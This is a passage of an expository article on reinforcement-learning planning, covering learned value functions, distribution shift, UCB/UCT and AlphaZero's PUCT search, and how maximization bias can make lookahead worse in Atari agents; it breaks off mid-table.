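# Learned value functions in planning: distribution shift and confidence sets

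## What is a learned value function, and what is distribution shift?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program makes a sequence of decisions, each of which can change its situation and earn a reward, and tries to collect as much reward as it can over time. A value function gives the total future reward the program can expect from each situation. Computing this function exactly is infeasible for a game as large as Go, so programs learn an approximation, usually a neural network, from examples. Planning programs such as AlphaZero, which DeepMind built for chess, shogi and Go, look some moves ahead and use the approximation to estimate the reward after that. The approximation tends to be accurate in situations similar to the examples but can be very inaccurate in others. Distribution shift is the difference between the situations in the examples and the situations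 in which the program uses the learned function.

### States, rewards and values

The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process. A state s describes the situation, for instance a chess position or the location of a vehicle. An action a is one of the choices available in that state. After each action, the environment gives a numerical reward r(s, a) and moves to a next state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a). This probability depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones, which is what "Markov" means. A policy π is a rule that gives an action, or probabilities over actions, for each state.

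Total reward must be limited in time. One way is to count rewards over a fixed number of steps H, called the horizon, as *The Power of Resets in Online Reinforcement Learning* (Mhammedi, Foster and Rakhlin, 2024) does. The other is to multiply each reward by a discount factor γ, a number below 1, once for every step of delay. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) calls 1/(1−γ) the effective horizon. When γ is 0.99, the effective horizon is 100 steps, and a reward loses half its weight after about 69 steps.

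Two value functions follow from this. The state value V is the expected discounted reward from a state onwards under a policy:

V^π(s) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ], starting in s and following π.

The action value Q^π(s, a) is the same sum, except that the first action is a, whatever π would have chosen. V⋆ and Q⋆ stand for the values under an optimal policy. They satisfy the Bellman equation:

Q⋆(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · E[ max over a′ of Q⋆(s′, a′) ].

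In words, an action is worth its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best next action. A Bellman backup computes the right-hand side with estimates in place of the true values. The greedy policy of a value function takes the action with the highest Q in each state. If only V is available, finding that action takes one backup per action, which requires a way to find out where each action leads. If the value function were exactly V⋆ or Q⋆, the greedy policy would be optimal and no search would be needed.

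When the states are few enough to list in a table, repeated backups converge to the correct values. Chen and colleagues prove that each full sweep over the table multiplies the largest error in it by at most γ, so the errors shrink toward zero. This guarantee covers even the worst state because the sweep visits every state. A network trained on a small sample of states has no comparable guarantee.

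### Why lookahead stops early

A planner that has the rules of a game could in principle follow every line of play to its end. With b actions per state and d steps, there are b^d lines. Go has very roughly 100 moves per position and 200 moves per game, which gives 10^400 lines. So the planner stops after a few steps and assigns a learned value to the states where it stops, the leaves of its search tree.

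An example tree has two moves, A and B, and two replies to each. Only the first move gives a reward, and there is no discounting.

| First move | Reward | Second move | Learned value of the leaf | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | A1 | 4 | 5 |
| A | 1 | A2 | 5 | 6 |
| B | 0 | B1 | 3 | 3 |
| B | 0 | B2 | 8 | 8 |

Backing up the best total gives A a value of 6 and B a value of 8, so the planner plays B. Suppose that three of the four leaf values are right, but the state after B2 is unlike anything in the training data and its true value is 2. Then the best available after B is 3, and the planner loses 3 points by playing B, or 4 if it goes on to play B2. A single wrong leaf caused this mistake because its value was too high and the backup takes a maximum.

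Discounting barely reduces errors over a short search. An error at depth k reaches the root with weight γ^k, so at γ = 0.99, about 90% of it remains after ten steps of lookahead.

Instead of using a learned value, a planner can estimate the value of a leaf with rollouts. Each rollout simulates a trajectory from the leaf under some policy π and adds up the rewards. The average over many rollouts approaches the leaf's true V^π, even if the leaf is unlike any state in the learned function's training data. But each rollout may have to run for the whole remaining horizon, and the average estimates the value of the rollout policy, which may choose worse actions than the planner would.

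### Fitting the function, and what a low error means

Learning a value function is ordinary regression. One collects states s₁, s₂, … with a target number yᵢ for each, and adjusts the network to make the average of (V(sᵢ) − yᵢ)² small. The simplest target is the return, the sum of rewards that actually followed the state. It is right on average but noisy, since one game may turn on luck. A bootstrapped target replaces most of that sum with the network's own current estimate: r + γV(s′), or r + γ max Q(s′, a′) when one is fitting Q⋆. This cuts the noise, and in exchange any error in the estimate at s′ leaks into the target for s. Many systems mix the two. MuZero, a successor of AlphaZero that also learns its own model of the game, uses n steps of real reward and then a value estimate that its search produced n steps later, as He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) describe in *What model does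 MuZero learn?*

The average in that objective runs over the training states, in the proportions in which they occur. The leaf after B2 had an error of 6, and so a squared error of 36. If states of that kind make up one in 100,000 of the training data, they add 0.00036 to the mean squared error, which no one would notice. If they are absent, they add nothing. A planner that meets such a state at one leaf in ten faces a contribution of 3.6 from the same error. In general, for training distribution D₁ and distribution of use D₂,

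average error under D₂ ≤ [ max over s of D₂(s)/D₁(s) ] × average error under D₁,

and in the example the ratio is 10,000. Where D₁ gives a state no weight at all, the bound is infinite.

That is too gloomy in general, since networks do generalise and a new state may resemble old ones. *Bellman-consistent Pessimism for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) therefore measures shift by how much errors can grow between two distributions for functions in the class being fitted, instead of by the raw ratio. *Provably Efficient Q-learning with Function Approximation via Distribution Shift Error Checking Oracle* (2019) uses a related device, a subroutine that starts from a predictor's small error on D₁ and computes, over the whole function class, an upper bound on its error on D₂. Low training error can sometimes guarantee low error on a new distribution, but only if the function class is restricted.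 The confidence sets of the later theory build on this idea.

### Three kinds of distribution shift

Researchers define distribution shift differently. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, reserve the term for cases where some part of the interaction changes, such as the starting states or the transition probabilities. Their definition excludes a mismatch that arises only because the agent updated its policy. Researchers who study planning or learning from fixed datasets usually use the term more broadly, for any difference between the states a function was trained on and the states where it is used. The broader definition suits value functions better, because a network's error at an unfamiliar state does not depend on how the state arose. However, it groups together three situations with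 different causes and remedies.

Search itself causes one of them, by evaluating moves that the agent would not play. That is what search is for. But the training data come from moves the agent did play, and a program that never gives away its queen has hardly any data on positions where it has just done so. He and colleagues measured an effect of this sort in MuZero on three small control tasks and games. From states that the trained agent visited, they took every possible sequence of four or eight actions and compared the reward that MuZero's learned model predicted with the reward that the real environment paid. In all three environments, the less likely the agent was to play a sequence, the larger the error. (The errors here belong to the learned model's reward predictions and not to a value network at a leaf, so the result carries over to a planner with perfect rules only by analogy.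 The cause, data from the agent's own play, is the same.)

In other cases, a change in the environment brings the agent to new states. For example, an agent may learn to cross a grid with fixed obstacles, and then the obstacles start moving. An unfamiliar opponent has the same effect, because an opponent's replies are part of the agent's environment. Of the three cases, Wibowo and colleagues would call only this one a distributional shift. They compared learning algorithms under changes to different parts of the interaction and found that the ranking of the algorithms depended on which part had changed, so coping with one kind of change does not show that a system can cope with another.

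The agent's own progress can also cause distribution shift, because an improved policy visits different later states than the policy that gathered the data. He and colleagues saved MuZero agents at several points in training and used the model from one point to evaluate the policy from another. Each model was most accurate on the policy from the same point in training, and in two of the three environments early models made large errors about later, better policies. The effect was weaker in the third, the Atari game Breakout, possibly because the test there covered only 5 steps, against 10 in the others. Errors like these can limit planning, because searching more with the current model will not find a better policy if the model does not assign that policy a higher value.

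*Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a tutorial on learning from fixed datasets, adds that maximization itself makes the problem worse. A planner that picks the highest of many estimates tends to pick overestimates, as happened with B2.

These kinds of shift have different remedies. An agent that can keep acting will gather data with its improved policy, and the value function catches up after a lag. *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that a learner with a fixed dataset lacks this correction, which is why its errors are much more severe. Continued play helps less with moves that the agent considers only during search. Because it doesn't play them, more games won't correct its errors about them unless something makes it try them deliberately. If the environment changes, there may be no data on the new conditions until after the change.

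### Two kinds of uncertainty

To explore deliberately, a planner has to distinguish places where its value estimates are unreliable from places where outcomes are merely random. Suppose an action leads to a coin toss that gives a reward of 10 or 0, so its value is 5. After 10,000 tosses, the average reward will very probably be within 0.1 of 5, but the next toss will still differ from the value by 5. Chen and colleagues express this spread in outcomes as the variance of the next state's value, which is 25 for the coin and is a fixed property of the environment. Now suppose the reward in another state is always 7, but the agent has never entered that state. The network's estimate of its value could be anything, even though the reward isn't random.

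Epistemic uncertainty, such as the uncertainty about that unvisited state, comes from a lack of data. More data removes it, but does not remove the randomness of the coin. Some methods model that randomness directly. For example, Bellemare, Dabney and Munos (2017), in *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning*, learn the whole distribution of the return and not just its mean. Even with perfect knowledge of that distribution, we could not predict how the coin will land, and a wide predicted distribution does not by itself mean that the prediction is poor.

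The training error mixes the two. With returns as targets, a network that predicts exactly 5 for the coin still has a squared error of 25 there, while the unvisited state adds no error because there is no data for it. A planner that always collected more samples where its observed errors were largest would therefore keep tossing the coin indefinitely.

### Simulators and how much they allow

A simulator is a program that takes a state and an action and returns a reward and a next state. Examples include a program that applies the rules of chess and the physics engine behind a virtual robot. How much a planner can do about unreliable values depends on which states it is allowed to start the simulator from.

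Under online access, the learner can only start at an initial state and play forward, as in real life. Under local access, it can also reset to any state it has already encountered. Under unrestricted access, it can query any state and action, whether or not it has reached them. Krishnamurthy, Li and Sekhari (2025) call this a generative model or global simulator in *The Role of Environment Access in Agnostic Reinforcement Learning*. Unrestricted access is the most convenient assumption for proofs, but it is often unrealistic. As Yin, Thiagarajan and colleagues (2023) explain in *Sample Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning via Local Planning*, the learner would have to know in advance which positions and velocities of a robot arm are physically possible, or which images are valid frames of a video game. Local access avoids this problem because any state that has already occurred must be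 possible. Implementing it only requires saving the simulator's state and loading it later.

Tree search depends on resets of this kind, since every simulated line starts from the current position. Mhammedi and colleagues note that AlphaGo and its successors use local access during both training and play, whereas their own work aims for policies that don't need the simulator after training. Local access also lets the learner check a value estimate directly. It can return to the same state, take the same action many times, and average the reward plus the estimated value of the next state, which approximates the Bellman backup well even when the environment is random. To collect new data, Yin and colleagues' method scores stored states by how uncertain the agent is about their value and restarts from the most uncertain ones it samples. With local access, the learner cannot reset to a state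 until some trajectory has reached it.

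## How does AlphaZero search, and what does its exploration bonus measure?

AlphaZero chooses each move by running several hundred simulations from the current position. Each simulation follows one line of play, and at each step the program must choose between a move that has done well so far and one it has hardly tested. The same choice arises in a simpler problem, the multi-armed bandit, and AlphaZero's selection rule modifies a solution to that problem.

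### Bandits and sampling noise

In a bandit problem, a player repeatedly picks one of K slot machines, or arms. Arm i pays an independent random reward between 0 and 1, with a fixed but unknown mean μᵢ. Regret is the amount the player loses, on average, by not pulling the best arm every time. Always pulling the arm with the highest average so far can cause large regret, because the best arm may pay nothing on its first pull and never be pulled again.

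UCB1, a rule that Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer published in 2002, adds a bonus to each average. The player pulls the arm with the highest value of

x̄ᵢ + √(2 ln n / nᵢ),

where x̄ᵢ is the average reward from arm i so far, nᵢ is the number of times the player has pulled it, and n is the total number of pulls. The size of the bonus comes from Hoeffding's inequality: the chance that the average of nᵢ independent rewards falls more than ε below its mean is at most exp(−2nᵢε²). Substituting the bonus for ε gives exp(−4 ln n), which is 1/n⁴. So the average plus the bonus is very probably at least μᵢ. After 1,000 pulls in total, an arm with 100 pulls has a bonus of 0.37 and an arm with 900 pulls has a bonus of 0.12. An arm that the player neglects slowly regains its bonus, because ln n keeps growing, and eventually it gets another try.

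The bonus bounds only the sampling noise in an average of independent rewards. If a faulty meter adds 0.3 to every reward from one arm, the average converges to a value 0.3 too high, but the bonus shrinks exactly as it would with a working meter.

### UCT and its worst cases

In 2006, Kocsis and Szepesvári turned UCB1 into a planning method, UCT, by treating every node of a search tree as a bandit. The arms at a node are its moves, and a move's reward is the total reward the simulation collects after taking it.

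These rewards are not independent draws with a fixed mean, because they come from a mixture of good and bad replies to the move, and that mixture changes as the search identifies the good ones. Coquelin and Munos (2007), in *Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search*, conclude that the average plus the bonus may then not be a true upper bound on a node's value.

The dependence also undermines the original proof that UCT converges to the best move. Shah, Xie and Xu (2019), in *On Reinforcement Learning Using Monte Carlo Tree Search with Supervised Learning*, point out that one of its lemmas requires a conditional independence that does not hold in the tree. The proof works up from the leaves and at each level requires large deviations in regret to be exponentially rare. Earlier research on bandits showed that they are only polynomially rare under UCB, even when the reward distributions are fixed,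 so the lemma may be impossible to repair. Shah and colleagues use a different bonus, which grows as a power of the visit count instead of its logarithm, and prove convergence for environments with deterministic transitions, such as chess and Go. They note that AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor, had already used a polynomial bonus.

Convergence can still be slow. In a tree only two levels deep, UCT does well: *On Effective Parallelization of Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2020) bounds its regret after t simulations by

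Σ over inferior moves k of [ (8/Δₖ + 2Δₖ) ln t + Δₖ ],

where Δₖ is the difference in value between the best move and move k. If there is one inferior move and it is worse by 0.1, the bound after 100,000 simulations is about 920, whereas playing that move every time would cost 10,000.

Deeper trees can be far worse. Coquelin and Munos construct a chain of D decisions. At each one the search can stop and collect a reward, which is 1/D smaller at every step down the chain, or it can continue. Only continuing to the very end pays the full reward of 1. Until the search finds that reward, continuing appears to be worth at least 1/D less than stopping, so UCT continues only when the bonus covers the gap. If n_d is the number of visits to the node at depth d, this means

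√(2 ln n_{d−1} / n_d) ≥ 1/D, and therefore n_{d−1} ≥ exp( n_d / 2D² ).

With 100 decisions, the condition hardly matters near the bottom of the chain. Visit counts there are small, so the bonuses are much larger than the gap and the search splits its visits about evenly between stopping and continuing. Each level therefore needs roughly twice as many visits as the one below. But once a node needs 300,000 visits, its parent needs 3.3 million, and the node above that needs about 10^71.

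Coquelin and Munos obtain a regret of D−1 nested exponentials for UCT, whose regret grows logarithmically only after a delay of that order. Replacing the logarithm in the exploration bonus with a square root reduces the nested exponentials to two, exp(exp(D)), which is still impractical for a deep tree. *Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants* (Orseau and Munos, 2024) reports super-exponential regret for AlphaGo's search as well. These are worst cases, in which every step towards the best outcome looks slightly worse than stopping. Most game positions are not like that, though a chess sacrifice has a somewhat similar structure, since it loses material at once and gains something only several moves later.

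### One simulation, step by step

AlphaZero keeps UCT's tree but changes the exploration bonus and evaluates leaves with a neural network instead of rollouts. Given a position s, the network outputs a policy prior P(s, a) for each move a and a value v. For each move, the tree stores the prior, the visit count N(s, a) and the average value Q(s, a). *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou et al., 2019) gives the details for MuZero, whose search follows AlphaZero's closely and uses the same exploration constants in board games. Values in that paper run from 0 for a loss to 1 for a win. One simulation has four steps.

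1. Selection. Starting from the current position, the search takes the move with the highest PUCT score at each node until it reaches a position that is not yet in the tree.
2. Expansion. The search adds this position as a new leaf. All its moves start with N = 0 and Q = 0.
3. Evaluation. The network runs once on the new position and supplies its priors and its value v. If the game has ended there, AlphaZero uses the actual result instead of v.
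4. Backup. For every move along the path, Q becomes (N·Q + v)/(N + 1) and N increases by 1. In a two-player game, v switches between the two players' points of view at each level.

The PUCT score in the selection step is

Q(s, a) + c · P(s, a) · √N / (1 + N(s, a)), with c = 1.25 + ln( (N + 19,653) / 19,652 ),

where N is the total number of visits to all the moves from s. The factor c grows very slowly, from 1.25 at the start to 1.29 after 800 visits. AlphaZero runs 800 simulations per move, and the number of visits that each move at the root has received then determines what it plays.

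Unlike PUCT, UCB1 gives an untried arm an infinite bonus, so the player tries every arm once before repeating any. In a Go position with 200 legal moves, that would use up a quarter of the 800 simulations. PUCT multiplies the bonus by the network's prior, so the search can ignore moves with a low prior and go much deeper along the others. PUCT's bonus also shrinks as 1/(1 + N(s, a)), while the sampling noise in an average shrinks more slowly, as one over the square root of the number of samples. With the total visit count held fixed, raising a move's visits from 100 to 10,000 would divide a UCB1 bonus by 10 and a PUCT bonus by about 100.

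PUCT's bonus also has hardly any sampling noise to bound. Chess is deterministic, and a fixed network always gives the same value for the same position. The values that the search averages below a move differ because they belong to different positions. The bonus is better understood as a schedule for distributing visits than as a margin of error.

What distribution does this schedule lead to? Each visit to a move lowers its bonus, so the moves that the search keeps visiting end up with nearly equal scores. Call that common score α. Solving for the share of visits y(a) that each move receives gives

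y(a) ≈ λ · P(s, a) / (α − Q(s, a)), with λ = c/√N.

The same shares maximize Σ y(a)·Q(s, a) − λ·KL(P, y), where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far y departs from the prior P. Grill and colleagues developed this account in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization* (2020). In this account, AlphaZero's search balances a high average value against a penalty for departing from the prior, and the penalty shrinks as visits accumulate. The objective uses each Q as given, whether it comes from a familiar or an unfamiliar position.

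### The training loop

AlphaZero starts with random network weights and learns by playing against itself. It runs a search for each move and stores the share of visits that each root move received, then stores the result when the game ends. It trains the network's policy output to predict the visit shares and the value output to predict the result. The updated network guides the searches in the next games, which should produce better visit shares. In Schrittwieser and colleagues' board-game runs, training draws on the most recent million games, and self-play switches to the latest network every 1,000 training steps.

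If the program always played its most visited move, it would see a narrow range of positions, so AlphaZero adds randomness to self-play. Before each search it mixes noise into the priors at the root:

P′(a) = (1 − ε)·P(a) + ε·η(a),

where η is a random set of probabilities from a Dirichlet distribution. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine trained in AlphaZero's way, used ε = 0.1, according to Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*. Its settings make η very uneven, so that in any one search a few moves receive most of the noise.

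The program also samples its move instead of always playing the most visited one, with probabilities proportional to N(s, a)^(1/T), where T is the temperature. Suppose three moves have 700, 90 and 10 visits. The second move is played 11% of the time at T = 1 and less than 2% of the time at T = 0.5. In board games, AlphaZero samples only in the opening moves.

In *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, Braun (2026) trained an AlphaZero-style player for 2.5 days on a single machine with eight GPUs. About half of its games began after up to eight random legal moves. The rest restarted from stored positions in earlier games, with a plausible move that had not been played in the earlier game. These restarts favored positions where search had substantially corrected the network's value, and they use local simulator access during training. Braun attributes the player's strength to the system as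 a whole, so it is hard to tell how much the restarts contributed.

All of this widens the training data, but mostly around the program's own play. Root noise affects only the moves at the root. Deeper in the tree, the search uses the raw priors, including those for the opponent's replies. The training loop can also reinforce a mistake. If a root move receives no visits, its training target is exactly 0, which lowers its prior and makes a visit in the next search even less likely.

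### How long a low prior can hide a move

Suppose the search is considering a move that loses to one strong reply, and the network gives this refutation a prior of only 0.01. Another reply has a value of 0.6 for the opponent and nearly all the remaining prior. With c fixed at 1.25, the untried refutation has a score of 0.0125·√N, because its Q starts at 0. The other reply has a score of 0.6 plus a bonus of about 1.24/√N. The refutation overtakes it when √N reaches 50, or after about 2,500 visits. The slow growth of c reduces this to about 2,150. Both figures are well above AlphaZero's 800 simulations per move, and only some of those simulations reach this node.

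Much of the delay comes from the starting value of 0, which treats an untried move as a certain loss. If untried moves started at 0.4, the search would first try the refutation after about 430 visits. For this reason, Braun's player and Leela in normal play both start untried moves at a value below the parent's. Root noise can also help. With ε = 0.1, if 30% of the noise happened to fall on the move, its prior would rise to 0.039 and the search would first try it after about 200 visits. But the noise applies only at the root, and here the refutation is one level below it.

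The value network determines what happens after the first visit. If it correctly gives the position after the refutation a value of 0.95 for the opponent, the refutation's score rises to about 1.26, and nearly every later visit goes to it. But the node's average still includes 2,500 visits at around 0.6, and another 2,500 would raise it only to about 0.78. If the network wrongly gives the position a value of 0, the refutation gets its second visit after about 9,600 visits to the node and its third after about 21,300.

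Treating search as regularized optimization does not explain this delay. If the refutation's Q of 0.95 were known, the formula for y(a) would give the move about 87% of 800 visits, even with a prior of 0.01. The actual search gives it none because its Q is still 0.

Sandmann and colleagues measured how much search it takes to overcome a misleading prior. They collected 8,648 chess puzzles in which an intermediate layer of Leela's policy network ranked the winning move first, but the final output ranked another move first. Most of these puzzles involve a sacrifice, and the final layers shift towards safer play, which is sensible in most games but wrong in these. They think the positions most likely never occurred in training. They then ran the full engine with different limits on how many positions it could search, once with its normal prior and once with a prior read from the layer before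 the last. The table gives the share of puzzles in which the engine played the winning move.

| Positions searched | Normal prior | Prior from the layer before the last |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0% | 43.7% |
| 8 | 53.7% | 75.3% |
| 32 | 78.3% | 86.4% |
| 128 | 92.0% | 94.8% |
| 800 | 97.8% | 98.6% |
| 2,048 | 99.1% | 99.3% |

So search corrected nearly all of these errors, and a better prior mainly reduced the amount of search needed. But the conditions were favourable. The median prior on the winning move was 0.16, far above the 0.01 in the example. In 97% of the puzzles, the value network already gave a higher value to the position after the winning move than to the position after the policy's choice. The selection also kept only puzzles where, after the first winning move, the policy gave each of the player's later winning moves a probability above 50%.

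The remaining failures fit the calculation above. Sandmann and colleagues also ran the search with Leela's self-play settings, which give every root move at least one visit. The search still failed to favour the winning move in 49 puzzles. In most of these, the value network rated the position after the winning move as lost, so the search gave that move few visits.

PUCT takes longer to try a move when its prior is much closer to zero. Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models*, argue that networks give sharp refutations such priors on unfamiliar boards because these moves were rare in self-play, and that PUCT then needs an impractical number of simulations to try them. The example above supports the point about simulations, since a prior of 0.0001 would delay the first visit until after about 1.2 million. But they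 give no measurements of the priors on such boards, so it is hard to know how often this happens.

They measured playing strength instead. They had a language model write and revise search code, and they say the resulting rules escape this trap by using root noise that fades during the search and a milder penalty on untried moves. They compared these rules with PUCT on 17 games, using the same frozen networks for both. The new rules ranked above PUCT in 52.9% of the comparisons, with a standard error of 8 percentage points, so there was no detectable difference. If hidden refutations had been making PUCT lose many games, one would expect a bigger improvement. But the networks were small and the matches were ordinary games, not a selection of unfamiliar boards, so the result is only weak evidence against the mechanism.

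### Errors that more visits correct, and errors they leave

In both the calculation and the Leela experiment, search works when it reaches positions that the network evaluates more accurately than the starting position. The clearest case is when search reaches the end of the game. Suppose the network gives a position a value of 0.7, but the opponent can force checkmate in two moves. Once the search reaches the checkmate, AlphaZero takes the result from the rules of the game, so the value at that leaf contains no network error. Further visits concentrate on the mating line and pull the average down towards 0. Almost half of Sandmann and colleagues' puzzles end in checkmate. Search can make a similar correction when a position is hard to judge in the middle of an exchange of pieces but easy to judge once the exchange is over.

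Braun tested how much looking further ahead improves play by changing only the amount of search. With the same frozen network and the same opponent, increasing the search from 200 to 1,600 visits per move raised the match score from 0.318 to 0.748. Over the middle and upper part of that range, each doubling of visits added about 81 points of Elo, the usual scale of playing strength in chess.

Now suppose a move leads to a blocked position with a true value of 0.4. The network has seen few positions like it and overestimates every one the search can reach from there by 0.3, and the end of the game is too far away to reach. After n visits, the average value of the move is

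average true value of the leaves + average network error at the leaves.

The errors are all 0.3, so the second term, their average, is 0.3 after any number of visits. It would shrink roughly as 1/√n if the errors were independent and as often negative as positive. Suppose the move's prior is 0.5. When it has 10 of the 20 visits at its node, its bonus is 0.25. When it has 9,000 of 10,000, the bonus is only 0.009, even though c has grown to 1.66, while the move's value is still 0.7 and its error is still 0.3. Replacing PUCT's bonus with UCB1's would not help, because that bonus is 0.045 at 9,000 visits, and the interval 0.7 ± 0.045 lies far above 0.4.

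A small bonus therefore means that the search has visited a move many times relative to its prior and to the visits to other moves. The bonus can be small even when the values below that move are unreliable because, unlike a bonus for epistemic uncertainty, it does not depend on how much training data the network had near the leaves being evaluated.

The same limit appears in the theory. For a tree of depth k and a value function whose error is at most ε₀ at every state, Shah and colleagues prove that the search's estimate V̂ₙ after n simulations satisfies

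| E[V̂ₙ(s)] − V⋆(s) | ≤ γ^k · ε₀ + O(n^(−c)),

where the exponent c is a constant between 0 and 1/2. More simulations shrink only the second term. (That term can hide constants that grow with the depth, so the bound is compatible with the enormous delays in Coquelin and Munos's chain.) To reduce the first term, one must search deeper or improve the value function.

Shah and colleagues do the latter by alternating search with learning. They run the search from many states, fit a new value function to the results by averaging over each state's nearest neighbours, and repeat. Each round starts with a smaller ε₀, and the process converges to V⋆. The number of samples needed for an error of ε grows roughly as 1/ε^(m+4) when states have m dimensions, so with 10 dimensions, halving the error takes about 16,000 times as many samples. The proof also assumes unrestricted simulator access, meaning that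 the learner can start a search from any state, so the training data can cover the whole state space and avoid distribution shift. AlphaZero's training data instead come from its own games. Chess also has no discounting, so γ^k is 1 and the bound doesn't reduce the leaf error at any depth.

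## Why can looking further ahead make decisions worse?

Averaging did not remove the error in the blocked position because the error was the same at every leaf. Errors that are negative as often as positive can also mislead a search, because the search acts on the highest of many estimates, which tends to have a large positive error. Looking further ahead adds more estimates to the comparison, many of them for states the agent would not reach by its own play.

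### The highest of many estimates

Suppose an agent can choose between one familiar action, whose value of 1.0 it knows exactly, and 17 unfamiliar ones, each worth 0.8. The network's estimates for the unfamiliar actions are right on average, but they have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.3. A given unfamiliar action has a 25% chance of looking better than the familiar one. The highest of 17 normal draws, however, lies on average 1.79 standard deviations above their mean, so

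E[highest estimate] = 0.8 + 1.79 × 0.3 ≈ 1.34.

In 99% of cases at least one of the 17 unfamiliar actions looks better than the familiar one, and the agent loses 0.2 by choosing it. If the standard deviation were 0.05, the highest estimate would average 0.89, and the agent would almost never make this mistake. This maximization bias also grows slowly with the number of estimates. If every state has 18 actions, there are 306 two-step sequences that start with an unfamiliar action, and the highest of 306 estimates lies about 2.9 standard deviations above the mean.

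### Adding search to a trained Atari agent

In *Improve Agents without Retraining*, Hallak, Dalal and colleagues (2021) found that this bias can make search harmful even when the planner knows exactly what each action leads to. They took publicly available Rainbow agents, which play Atari games by estimating Q for each action from the screen. The agents had trained without search on 50 million frames and already reached superhuman scores. Hallak and colleagues then added a search that used an Atari emulator as an exact simulator. At every move, the search tried all action sequences up to a small depth, added the real rewards along each sequence to the network's value at the end, and took the first action of the best sequence. Each action lasts four frames, so a search of depth 4 looks about a quarter of a second ahead.

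Scores are medians over 200 episodes at each search depth. In several games the search lowered the score, sometimes to the level of random play. The drop was largest at depth 1 and in Frostbite, which has 18 actions.

A frame from Breakout, a game in which the player moves a paddle to hit a ball, illustrates the failure. The ball is falling, and the network's estimates for the current state correctly favor moving the paddle left. But when the search looks one step ahead and uses the network to evaluate each resulting state, the state after moving left gets the lowest values, so the search chooses to move right. Hallak and colleagues explain that the trained agent nearly always moves left here, so the network has data on the state after that move and correctly gives it a low value, because the agent is about to lose the game. The network has hardly any data on the states after the other moves,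 and its estimates for them drift toward the higher values typical elsewhere.

Two measurements suggest that such frames were common. The agent and its own one-step search chose the same action in only 18% of states in Breakout and 1.96% in Frostbite. Breakout has four actions, so picking at random would have matched the agent 25% of the time, and in Frostbite the figure would have been 5.6%. The search thus matched the agent less often than chance would, as one would expect if it favors actions for being unfamiliar. (Some of the disagreements may be harmless, since different Atari actions can have the same effect.)

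The other measurement is the Bellman error, here the difference between the network's direct estimate of Q for an action and the estimate after one step of lookahead. The familiar actions, which are the ones the agent chose, did have more consistent values. Their error was on average lower than that of the other actions by a factor of 1.5 in Breakout and 2 in Frostbite.

### Subtracting the bias

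To correct the search, one has to know how large the bias is. Hallak and colleagues calculate it under two simplifying assumptions:

1. Each leaf estimate is normally distributed around the true value. Its standard deviation is σₒ if the sequence began with the agent's own choice of action, and a larger σₑ if it began with any other action.
2. The rewards along a sequence and the true value of its leaf depend only on the starting state and on whether the first action was the agent's own choice.

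The second assumption is a worst case in which the leaves within each group differ only by noise. With A actions, a tree of depth d has A^(d−1) leaves below the agent's own choice and A^d − A^(d−1) below the other actions. The bias of the maximum in each group, Bₒ or Bₑ, then depends only on the number of leaves and their noise. At depth 1, the agent's own choice has one leaf, so Bₒ is 0. If there are 17 other actions, Bₑ is about 1.8σₑ.

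Their method, Bellman-corrected tree search, subtracts the difference γ^d(Bₑ − Bₒ) from the estimate of every action except the agent's own choice. Under the two assumptions, the corrected estimates are on average in the right order. For large trees, the difference is approximately

Bₑ − Bₒ ≈ √(2 ln A) · (σₑ√d − σₒ√(d−1)) − (σₑ − σₒ)/2.

The method estimates the noise levels from the search itself. It treats the direct estimate of Q and the one-step estimate as two samples of the same quantity. The sample variance of two numbers is half their squared difference, so an action with Bellman error δ has an estimated standard deviation of |δ|/√2. The method uses the error of the agent's own action for σₒ and the average error of the other actions for σₑ.

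In the example with 17 unfamiliar actions, the correction subtracts 0.54 from each one's estimate. The highest corrected estimate then averages 0.80, which is the true value, and the chance of a mistake falls from 99% to about 11%. But because the correction is the same for every unfamiliar action, it lowers the estimates of good actions as much as those of overestimated ones. If one unfamiliar action is actually worth 1.2, its corrected estimate exceeds 1.0 only about 13% of the time, so the agent usually misses an action that is better by 0.2.

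With the correction, scores rose steadily with depth in all five games tested and exceeded the original agent's even at depth 1. Hallak and colleagues report that the score more than doubled at depth 4 and, in BeamRider, reached about five times the original at the greatest depth. The corrected search beat plain search at every depth in four of the games. In the fifth, Asteroids, plain search already helped and did as well as the corrected version.

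These gains come partly from tuning, because Hallak and colleagues multiplied the correction by a constant and tried several values. A constant of zero gives plain search and a very large one gives the original agent, so a well-chosen constant should rarely do worse than either. But that would not explain a doubling, which requires the search to find better actions than the agent's own and still choose them after the correction.

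The theory fits the experiment less well in two respects. The leaves of an Atari tree are nearly identical frames, a fraction of a second apart, so their errors are unlikely to be independent, and the true bias is probably smaller than the formula gives, though the tuned constant may compensate for this. The theory also does not readily explain why plain search partly recovers beyond depth 1. Hallak and colleagues point out that γ^d eventually shrinks the bias, but with γ = 0.99 three steps remove only 3% of it. With 18 actions, σₑ = 0.3 and half as much noise for the agent's own action, the difference in bias grows from about 0.5 at depth 1 to about 0.7 at depth 3. A more likely reason for the recovery, which the second assumption excludes, is that deeper trees contain more real rewards, which can separate good sequences from bad ones.

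### Training with the search

Hallak and colleagues also trained agents from scratch, using the search to choose every action and applying no correction. If such an agent overestimates an unfamiliar action, the search selects it, the agent takes it, and the worse-than-predicted result enters the training data. Training then lowers the estimate, and the state is no longer unfamiliar. A fixed network repeats the same mistake because its weights are not updated.

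They trained DQN, the simpler method that Rainbow extends, for two days at each search depth on the same hardware. The table compares the resulting scores with published scores for DQN and Rainbow without search, taken at the point in training that DQN would reach in two days.

| Game | Search depth 1 | Search depth 4 | DQN | Rainbow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroids | 2,093 | 17,929 | 1,664 | 1,594 |
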